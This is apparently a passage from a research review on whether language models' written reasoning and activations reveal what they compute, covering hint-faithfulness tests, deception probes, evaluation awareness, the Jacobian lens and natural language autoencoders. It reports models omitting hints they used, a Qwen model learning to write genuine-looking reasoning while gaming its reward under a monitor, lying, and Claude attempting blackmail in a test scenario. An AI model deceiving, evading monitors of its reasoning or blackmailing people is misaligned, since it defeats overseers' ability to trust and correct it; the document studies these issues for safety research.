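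The probability that at least one sampled response mentioned the professor hint reached almost 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B with 16 samples, but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. For hints in metadata or in visual marks, more samples made little difference. Gemma can put the professor hint into words, but someone who reads only one response may not see it mentioned. If each response had just a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 responses would mention it 89% of the time.

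Zaman and Srivastava also took reasoning that failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers. Reasoning that leaves out the hint can therefore still help the model reach the hinted answer.

### Reasoning that misdescribes the computation

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, misdescribes how it adds 36 and 59. Researchers traced which patterns in its activations contribute to the answer. Some patterns estimate that the sum is near 92, while others determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they produce 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

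The explanation is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9. But the explanation also includes carrying a 1, while the trace shows a rough estimate of the total instead. The model learned in training to produce correct sums and, separately, to imitate the explanations people write, so its explanations may not match how it computes the sums.

That explanation came after the answer, but reasoning written beforehand can be wrong in the same way. The researchers gave the model a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model can't calculate this cosine directly, but it was told that a person had got 4 as the final answer. It worked backwards from 4 to a cosine of 0.8 and presented this as a calculated result. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the reasoning led to that one instead. These are single examples, and the tracing method captures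 only part of the computation.

Other misdescriptions concern when the model settles on an answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, cut off the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at many points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

- A probe read the activations up to the cut. It combined activations from many positions, because probes on a single position did little better than chance.
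- The model itself had to choose an option immediately.
- A second model read the text up to the cut and reported which option the reasoning had settled on, or "N/A" if it hadn't settled on one.

On MMLU, whose questions mostly require recall, the first two methods were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the text reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the text reader's. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference averaged 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the two benchmarks differed less, with averages of 0.435 and 0.227.

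One question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave one option a probability of over 90% before the reasoning began, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative*.

The text misrepresents how certain the model already is, but the gap doesn't mean that the text hides the answer from every reader. Someone who knows the subject could answer an easy question without reading any of the reasoning, whereas the option of replying "N/A" discouraged the text reader from using its own knowledge.

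Across whole responses, however, doubt in the text tends to accompany doubt in the activations. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realization in 2% of steps in responses where the probe was confident throughout, compared with 4.5% in other responses. Boppana and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether doubt appeared first in the text or in the activations.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied problems that the models couldn't solve without written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, made the model answer and recorded its confidence. The answer usually settled in one abrupt step, which they call the *commitment boundary*. It came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for Gemma 4 26B and 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS 20B, depending on the task. After that point the models often kept hedging and rechecking,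 but this had little effect on the answer.

Scalena and colleagues changed 20% of the numbers in the text after the boundary, and GPT-OSS 20B kept its answer 95% of the time. When they removed that text and changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, it kept its answer 61% of the time. When they changed half the numbers instead, it kept its answer 72% of the time in the first test and 27% in the second. Enough errors in the later text can therefore still change an answer that the earlier text supports.

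### Reasoning that has to be written down

A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of dependent steps before it has to write a token. It has to use the text it writes to carry out longer chains of steps. Fan and Xiao (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that on sufficiently sequential tasks, replacing the reasoning with filler reduces any such model to the accuracy it could reach without reasoning. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, erasing the reasoning lowered the accuracy of open models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the tokens lowered it as much as erasing the reasoning did.

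In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculate upper limits on how much reasoning Google's Gemma 3 models can do without writing it down. They measure this as *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest computation that a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step.

One objection to the hint experiments is that they look for omissions where omissions are most likely, since a model can read "the answer is A" in a single pass without writing anything about it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, pursued this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), asking whether reasoning contains enough for monitoring rather than whether it contains everything.

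METR chose mathematics problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten, then added a clue to the answer. If the model then got the problem right, it must have used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements to puzzles, and METR measured how well each model could solve each clue without writing out its reasoning. The three earlier hints it tested this way were trivial for every model.

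METR examined 21,272 responses involving clues that models couldn't use without written reasoning. Only three plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for solving it. Under a stricter standard, which requires the model to acknowledge using the clue, the reasoning was unreliable even for complex clues. Models wrote down the calculation but often didn't mention where it came from.

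METR also had OpenAI's o3 model read the problem and the response, but not the clue, and judge whether the model that wrote the response had used a clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the responses that used a clue and correctly classified 96.2% of those that didn't. It still detected about 99% of clue use when the clue was trivial. But the task makes detection easier, because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a derivation. The unusual prompt METR used to make the models rely on the clues may also have made them mention the clues more often.

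The reply is convincing for plans and calculations that take many steps. But many things a monitor would want to know, such as whether the model is deferring to a user, take only one step. Gema and colleagues also found the opposite pattern to METR's, since models were less open about preferences they had to infer. Perhaps models can infer someone's politics from a few emails in a single pass. METR also acknowledges that even if the reasoning must appear in the text, people may not be able to understand it.

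### What the text adds to the prompt

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, derive a condition for when reading the reasoning can help. $X$ is the prompt, $Z$ is the written reasoning and $O$ is the model's output. $Y$ is a property of the output that a reader wants to predict, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. An ideal reader who gets the reasoning as well as the prompt predicts $Y$ more accurately by $\delta$, where

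$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z \mid X)}$$

The term $I(Y;Z \mid X)$ is the information about $Y$ that the reasoning provides beyond the prompt, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Reading the reasoning can't help if this term is zero, and can raise accuracy by at most 14 percentage points if it is 0.01 nats.

A high faithfulness rate doesn't by itself make a model's written reasoning useful for predicting its behaviour. If a model always follows the professor's hint, anyone who sees the prompt can predict its answer, so the reasoning adds nothing to the prediction even if it acknowledges the hint every time. If the model follows the hint half the time, faithful reasoning could provide as much as one bit of information.

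The same framework limits what follows from the reasoning being necessary. Because $Y$ depends on the output and the prompt, the information that the reasoning gives about the output splits into two parts:

$$I(O;Z \mid X) = I(O;Z \mid X, Y) + I(Y;Z \mid X)$$

If a model needs its reasoning to do the task, the left side is above zero. But the first term on the right, which covers other aspects of the output, may account for all of the information. For example, a plan for a program might show which algorithm the model will use without showing that the code detects the test cases.

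Actual readers do worse than the ideal reader for two reasons. They may misjudge what the model will output after writing this reasoning, which Anwar and colleagues call the *information gap*. They may also fail to recognize the property even when they know the output, which is called *elicitation error*.

Training can change how informative a model's written reasoning is about its output. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems where any negative number earned full reward, while a monitor penalized signs of cheating in the reasoning. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then answer with a negative number anyway. Adding a reward for reasoning that was informative about the output reduced this behavior.

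### Statements the activations contradict

A model may also state something it represents as false. *Deception probes* are designed to detect this from activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tested several. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes one of them, which adds the question "Was your last response deceptive?" after the model's response, fills in "No" as the reply, and reads the activations at that point. This probe separated deceptive responses from ordinary ones almost perfectly.

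Moustafa and colleagues then tested how well deception probes transfer to other kinds of lie. Using Mistral Small 3.1 24B, they trained probes on one collection of lies and honest answers and tested them on four others. The benchmark identifies lies by comparing a response with what the model states or demonstrates elsewhere. In one test, the model denies knowing the user's gender but uses that knowledge in other conversations.

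The table gives the AUC of an ordinary logistic regression at two depths. The last column is for probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie, which Moustafa and colleagues treat as a ceiling:

| Kind of lie | Transferred probe, 20% depth | Transferred probe, 66% depth | Same-kind probe, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
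| Wrong answers to questions in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

Across both depths, the transferred probe averages 0.47, slightly worse than chance, compared with a ceiling of 0.93. The follow-up question scores 0.41. For denials of hazardous knowledge, it usually scores honest responses as more deceptive than lies.

The ceiling may be too high as a measure of deception. The lies in the last row are all denials, so a probe trained on them might partly detect denials rather than lies. The lie detectors in *Rift* have the same weakness, because every lie came from a prompt that proposed a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions.

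Some of the failure comes from how the probes weight the activations. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested probes for Llama 3.1 8B on three new sets of deceptive responses. They limited the probe to a small subset of the main directions in which the training activations vary. With the right subset, it did nearly as well as a probe trained on the new set. The directions that an ordinary probe relied on most seemed to encode surface features of its training examples.

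Choosing the right directions in advance is harder. A language model judged whether the highest- and lowest-scoring examples along each direction suggested a general form of deception. Choosing directions this way closed 78% of the gap on a dataset about reporting insider trading, but only 25% on one about deliberate underperformance. A deception probe is therefore good evidence of a contradiction for the kinds of lie researchers have tested it on, but weak evidence for other kinds.

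### Recognizing a test without mentioning it

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, which makes the result less informative. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was in a test. Evaluation awareness is harder to detect when the model doesn't state it. Researchers look for it with probes, or by having another model describe the activations in words.

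Heidari and colleagues compared a probe with a reader of the text in six open-weight models. They built the probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested real use or an evaluation, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They averaged the differences between the paired activations to get a direction, then scored each prompt by how far its activation lay along that direction. At the best layer, the probe separated real conversations from prompts in MASK, an honesty test, with an AUC above 0.7 for every model. The two sets also differ in topic, style and length, which may account for some of the separation.

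Each model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts. A judge model rated the text of each response for evaluation awareness, from 0 (no sign of it) to 3 (the model changed its behaviour because of the test). For every model, at least 93.9% of responses scored 0.

The two measures agree broadly, but their scores on individual prompts are almost unrelated. Every model's activations distinguish tests from conversations to some degree, and every model occasionally shows awareness in its text. In the Olmo 3 models, both signals became stronger after the first stage of instruction training. Across prompts, however, the rank correlation between the two scores never exceeded 0.19 in either direction at any layer, and their mutual information stayed below 0.04 nats.

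Both results can hold because the AUC compares tests with conversations, whereas the correlation compares MASK prompts, which are all tests, with one another. Suppose the probe scores every conversation near 5 and every MASK prompt near −5, with small variations caused by the topic. The probe then separates the two groups perfectly. If the model mentions the test in 5% of its responses to MASK prompts, for reasons unrelated to the topic, the correlation among those prompts is zero.

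The rarity of these mentions also limits how strong a relationship could be measured. Only about five of the 3,000 responses from Nemotron 49B scored above 0. If each response counts as a separate case, even predicting those five perfectly would give a rank correlation of only about 0.07 and about 0.01 nats of information, so the weak result for that model is uninformative. Olmo 3 32B had about 183 such responses, which would allow a correlation of about 0.41 and 0.23 nats, so its weak result is more informative.

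Comparing the probe with random directions in the activations avoids part of this problem, because the same limit applies to both. The probe's highest correlation exceeded the random-direction baseline for only two of the six models, Qwen 3 32B (0.188 versus 0.134) and Olmo 3 7B (0.159 versus 0.124).

Pushing activations along the probe's direction still changed what some models wrote. The largest increase in the judge's average score was about 1.5 points for Qwen 3 8B, 0.7 for Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 for Olmo 3 32B. The strongest pushes were as large as an average activation, which is probably far more than the natural difference between two test prompts. Some of them made Qwen 3 32B return empty responses. So the direction can influence whether a model mentions a test, even though natural differences along it between test prompts barely predict when the model will.

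## Which part of the internal state a model can report

Models rarely mention a test even when their activations register it, possibly because a model can put only certain parts of an activation into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tried to identify those parts in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

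### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The simplest way to read an activation as words is the *logit lens*. It takes the matrix that turns a model's final vector into logits, applies it to a vector from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. This works fairly well in late layers, but earlier layers arrange information differently, so the lists there are often meaningless.

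The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, corrects for the layers in between. Suppose a researcher slightly changes the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the later layers and alters the final vector at that position and at every later one. For very small changes the effect is proportional to the cause, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian gives the proportions. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over positions and over 1,000 samples of ordinary text:

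$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\sum_{t}\sum_{s \ge t}\frac{\partial h^{(p)}_{L}(s)}{\partial h^{(p)}_{\ell}(t)}$$

Here $p$ runs over the text samples, $s$ runs over position $t$ and every later one, $L$ is the final layer, and $N$ is the number of terms in the sum.

Because the average covers later positions, it includes words that the model might write further on as well as the next one. Averaging over many texts removes effects that depend on one context and leaves what an activation generally tends to make the model say. The J-lens then applies the model's usual last steps:

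$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the logits, and norm is the model's standard rescaling of a vector. The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ leaves the activation unchanged. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a *lens vector*, the direction that on average makes one token more likely.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. On six sets of problems with known intermediate steps, the J-lens found those steps more often than the logit lens did. It also did better than the *tuned lens*, which researchers train to predict the model's output. The tuned lens tends to show the answer early and miss the steps. However, the J-lens's lists are mostly noise in roughly the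 first third of the layers, and in the last few they only show the next token.

### Splitting an activation in two

A model has far more lens vectors than its activations have entries, so some mixture of lens vectors can reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only small mixtures:

$$h = \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i + r, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

The $v_i$ are lens vectors, $S$ is a set of at most $k$ tokens, and $r$ is the part the mixture does not reproduce. The *J-space* is the set of all vectors these mixtures can form. Gurnee and colleagues usually set $k$ to 25 or less, because beyond about 25, adding another lens vector typically improves the fit no more than adding a random direction.

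The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most 10% of the variance at any layer, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain.

The researchers then split the vectors for individual concepts into the J-space part and the rest. To get each vector, they prompted the model with "Tell me about" and the concept, recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. With $k = 16$, the J-space part held a median of only 6% to 7% of a concept vector's variance.

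### Which part drives the report

To test the two parts, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The model answered "Soccer", which was also prominent in the J-lens list just before the answer. They then swapped soccer for rugby inside the activations by exchanging the amounts of the two directions and leaving everything else unchanged. The model then answered "Rugby".

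They repeated the test across 14 categories, always swapping in an item that was not among the model's ten most likely answers. A trial counted as a success if the new item reached the top five, even if the model did not choose it.

| What the researchers swapped | New item reached the top five |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

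The researchers scaled all the swaps to the same size. The J-space part has 6.5% of the variance, so it is about a quarter as long as the whole vector ($\sqrt{0.065} \approx 0.25$), while the remainder is nearly full length. Equalizing them enlarges the J-space part roughly fourfold relative to the remainder. The test therefore shows which directions have more effect when the changes are the same size, but not how much each part contributes at its natural size.

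The remainder's small effect could still come from the J-space, if later layers use the remainder to rebuild the concept there. To check, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the remainder again while holding the concept's lens coordinates at their original values at every position and layer. The effect fell to zero, but part of that drop may come from holding the coordinates fixed in the last layers. A word's lens vector nearly coincides there with the direction that sets the word's logit, so fixing its coordinate would block the new answer regardless of the route the information took.

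The clamp is more informative when it applies to an unspoken step, because the answer can still change. In the prompt about legs, swapping the unspoken concept "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. For 90 prompts of this kind, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for the unspoken concept without using the J-lens, by averaging activations from other prompts that implied it. The part of the vector in the J-space held about 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping that part produced the answer that fits the new concept in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. Clamping the concept's lens coordinates cut the remainder's success rate to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space.

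### Information the model uses without naming it

A model can use a property to predict text without the property's name appearing in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to continue passages whose lines had a fixed width. It broke its lines at about the right column, which requires some record of their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens lists. Replacing every lens vector for a number in the forties with one for a number in the sixties did not change where the lines broke.

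When asked how long a line in one of these passages was, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared at 20 positions. The same swap changed the answer to 65. When the model was asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed its answer from F to S. The model therefore had the count in both cases but moved it into the J-space only when a question required it.

In other cases the name is present but the model doesn't use it for the task. While the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens lists whatever the model was asked to do. Swapping it for "French" made the model name French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. With the same swap, the model still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted.

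Gurnee and colleagues found a similar division when they removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to write. Removing them across the widest band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but left sentiment classification and multiple-choice exam questions almost unaffected. Performance on school arithmetic fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The written steps may therefore store intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

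### What the percentages leave out

These results suggest that most of an activation is not in a form the model can readily report. A probe can use the whole activation, which would help explain why probes find properties that models don't state. Peng and Nuchged's findings are consistent with this, since their speech models' activations held information about emotion outside the directions that determined the answer.

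Variance doesn't measure information, so the J-space's small share of the variance doesn't mean that over 90% of a model's information goes unspoken. Suppose one entry of a vector is always 1 or −1, another is always 10 or −10, and all four combinations are equally likely. Each entry carries one bit, but the first accounts for only about 1% of the variance. The part outside the J-space may also repeat facts that the J-space part already holds. Gurnee and colleagues found that the features outside the J-space are mostly syntax and bookkeeping, which few readers would ask about.

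A model may also be able to report something that is outside the J-space. The line length, for example, was outside it until someone asked. The J-space shows what a model is ready to say at a given moment, while codification loss depends on what a receiver can learn from the message the model writes.

The J-lens may also miss reportable concepts, because it has only one vector per token. "Prompt injection" shows up only as two separate words, and an idea with no short name may not show up at all. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words, and the model's answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials. Most failures came when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, and swaps of number words failed especially often. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't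 match the lens vectors for number words.

Some of the findings are close to true by definition. Lens vectors are defined as the directions that make words more likely, so changing them should change what the model says. The "spider" experiment is stronger evidence, because the definition doesn't require a model to calculate the number of legs from a direction for a word it never writes.

### Criticism and replication

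Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the *global workspace* from a theory of human consciousness. In this theory, many specialized brain processes work separately and unconsciously, and a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that the results don't show whether Claude feels anything.

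In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the theory, call the finding a landmark but identify several differences from the brain, including capacity. People can hold about three or four items in working memory, while the J-space seemed to hold 25. Gurnee and colleagues responded to their questions with new experiments in which the model read long lists of words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far appeared in the J-lens lists at any time, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words all came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words in the set appeared by the time the model had read only the first few. Many active lens vectors can therefore represent a single idea.

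Dehaene and Naccache also asked whether information enters the J-space all at once, as it seems to enter human awareness. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the blend. From about a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between the two as the proportions changed. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as a sign of limited capacity but are not sure that the limits resemble those in humans.

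Another difference is that activity in the brain loops back, while a language model's layers run in one direction. Tait concludes in *Working Memory or Global Workspace* that the model has no workspace, because later layers never return information to earlier ones. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that a stack of layers can do what a loop does for a limited number of steps, and that the model can continue for longer by writing tokens and reading them back.

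In the newsletter article *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that the paper keeps little of the theory beyond what naturally goes with being reportable. He adds that the older logit lens already finds much of the same structure, and that the researchers drew the boundaries between layers after seeing the results. The paper concedes the last two points but reports that the logit lens is less reliable. Hoel's first objection and Tait's objection are about the comparison with consciousness, so the swap results would stand even if both are right.

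Other objections concern the experiments. Anthropic published several invited responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one, the consciousness researchers Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that some representations are unusually easy to report and reason with, but doubt that these form a single system. The J-lens picks out directions with large effects on later words, so they might all be influential for separate reasons.

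In another response, Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of language models, considers a simpler explanation for the reasoning results. The vectors for "France" and "Paris" might share a general direction for French things, so swapping France for another country would partly swap the capital too. Gurnee and colleagues had tested this by comparing swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different layers. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has the answer.

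Nanda's team got mixed results with Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping items in the naming task had a weak effect in the expected direction, and tests on translation and misspelled words worked. But in two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the simpler explanation may be correct for that model. Tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda suggests that the factual questions were too easy, and that the failures could come from the team's mistakes or from the model being weaker. For now, the strongest evidence that unspoken steps pass through the J-space comes from Claude.

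Nanda also questions an experiment on evaluation awareness. In a scenario that gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a reason to blackmail an executive, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens lists before the model had written anything. Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens vectors for these and similar words. The model then stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test in 3% of responses, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 out of 180, up from 0. They conclude that recognizing the test had helped to prevent blackmail. But removing these vectors also makes the model less likely to write the words, and Nanda points out that whether it writes them can affect what it does next.

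### Reporting an injected concept

The J-space experiments mostly test what a model says about a concept it was already using. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether models can report concepts that researchers inject into their activations. Gurnee and colleagues adapted this test. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and added the lens vector for a word such as "lightning" while the model read this message. They then wrote the start of the model's reply, which claimed to have detected an injected thought, and let the model name the thought.

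The model named the injected concept in most trials, and it did not write "lightning" elsewhere in the reply. Injecting just the J-space part of an ordinary concept vector worked nearly as well. Injecting the rest of the vector produced few reports, even at several times the strength.

Gurnee and colleagues also disabled some of the model's *attention heads*, the components that copy information from one token position to another. Disabling the 1% of heads that were best at copying J-space directions reduced the report rate from 54% to 9%, but disabling the same number of random heads did not reduce it. Reports of an injected concept therefore seem to depend on heads that carry J-space content from the message to the reply.

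The 54% has no matching false-alarm rate because the researchers had already written the claim of detection for the model. When they injected nothing, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". The test shows that a model can often identify an injected concept, but not that it can tell whether one was injected.

### Controlling a state that the text does not reveal

An accurate self-report doesn't always depend on the model's internal state. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which a model inferred its own temperature setting from the style of its text, which another model could also do. The paper therefore sets two conditions for *strict privileged access*. First, an observer with only the model's input and output can't reliably recover the information. Second, the model can, because its internal state encodes it. An injected concept,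 such as lightning, meets the first condition because nothing in the text mentions it.

Aoki and colleagues applied this standard to control. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) had earlier given models example sentences labeled by a probe, then asked them to write a new sentence with a particular label. The models succeeded, but if one label goes with kind acts and the other with cruel ones, a model can get the first label just by writing about a kind act.

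To rule this out, Aoki and colleagues required the model to write the same sentence on all 50 turns of a conversation. After each turn, a probe read the activations and the model received a score from 0 to 100, which it had to maximize without knowing what it measured. The score rewarded activations that the probe classified as positive in sentiment in one condition and negative in another, and was random in a third. Other versions used moral acceptability or truth instead of sentiment.

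They tested four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, at five layers each. After each turn, they also asked the models themselves to judge the sentence. The four models, five layers, three properties and two measures gave 120 comparisons between opposite rewards. The difference was statistically significant in the expected direction in 45 of them, but every effect was small, less than half a standard deviation on the probe's output. More than half of the 45 were for sentiment.

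The random scores are a check on false alarms. At the middle layer, the probe's sentiment reading rose over the conversation even when the scores were random, so evidence of control has to come from a difference between conditions, not from a rise under the positive reward alone.

Even that difference might not require privileged access. If sentiment drifts upwards in every condition, scores will rise when the reward is for positive sentiment and fall when it is for negative. A model that treats high scores as praise could then become more positive just from reading them. This might help explain why so many of the significant results involved sentiment.

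Control looks much easier when the prompt names the target. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, and "orange" rose to the top of the J-lens list at several layers. Anyone who read the instruction could have guessed that word, so the result doesn't meet the stricter standard. The two studies also used different models. In addition, a model may be able to control a state when asked but be unable to work out from 50 scores which state to control. Aoki and colleagues note that failing their test does not show that a model lacks the ability.

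## Turning an activation into text and back

The J-lens describes an activation as a list of single tokens, so it can miss an idea that takes several words to express. In a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), one model describes an activation in a few sentences, and a second model rebuilds the activation from those sentences. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more of the original's information the sentences preserve. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the method and applied it to Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

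### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where the vector for one token would normally go. It then writes four or five short passages, fewer than 500 tokens in total. The *reconstructor* keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned transformation turns its own last activation into an estimate of the original activation.

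Training minimizes the squared error between the two vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(h)}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is an activation scaled to length one, $z$ is a description sampled from the verbalizer AV, and $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's estimate of $h$. The reconstructor learns by regression, with descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbalizer outputs words, which can't change by tiny amounts, so it learns by reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely.

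The reconstruction score is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$ gives a score of 0, and a perfect copy gives 1.

The loss doesn't require readable text, so the verbalizer would still earn the full reward if it wrote gibberish that the reconstructor could decode. Untrained copies write nonsense because they have never received an activation from a later layer as input. In early experiments that started from such copies, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the FVE rose.

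Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a supervised *warm start*. They cut texts off at random points and record the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the same text and summarizes the features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Later training penalizes the verbalizer for drifting too far from this style. The warm start introduces unknown biases, since the verbalizer begins by imitating one model's guesses about what another represents internally.

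The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. The score rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain takes much more training than the last. For Gemma 3 27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, the developer ceselder reports a similar rise for another open model, from 0.53 to about 0.78.

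### What a score of 0.7 means

An FVE of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average activation. It doesn't mean the text conveys 70% of what the activation represents. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most about a tenth of the variance, so a reconstruction that lost only that part could still score about 0.9 while missing most of what the model can readily report. Conversely, the 30% missing at an FVE of 0.7 could be mostly detail that no reader needs.

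The score also depends on how much a model's activations have in common. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, show that if both vectors have the same fixed length, the squared error depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them. For vectors of length one,

$$\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2 = 2(1 - \cos\theta)$$

If the average activation has length $a$, always guessing that average gives an error of $1 - a^2$. An FVE of 0.7 then corresponds to a cosine of 0.89 when $a$ is 0.5 and 0.95 when $a$ is 0.8.

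*Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev) describes a similar, independently developed method for Qwen 3 8B. The descriptions are at most 128 tokens long, and the reconstructions have a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original activations. That similarity would correspond to an FVE of 0.47 if $a$ were 0.5, but would be worse than guessing the average if $a$ were 0.8, so it isn't directly comparable with the scores for Claude.

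Chalnev's tests show how little a reconstruction score reveals about particular facts. When the encoder turned each of 1,000 descriptions back into a vector, the nearest original activation was the right one 95.7% of the time. GPT-5 then answered yes/no questions using the descriptions, and Chalnev compared its accuracy with that of linear probes on the same activations:

| Property | Probe on the activation | GPT-5 reading the description |
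|---|---|---|
| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

Each row compares what a probe can recover from a sender's state with what a receiver can recover from a message about that state, so it can be converted into a codification loss. Under the simplifying assumptions of the earlier worked example, the probe extracts about 0.49 bits of usable information about sentiment and GPT-5 extracts 0.15 bits from the description, so the loss is about 0.33 bits.

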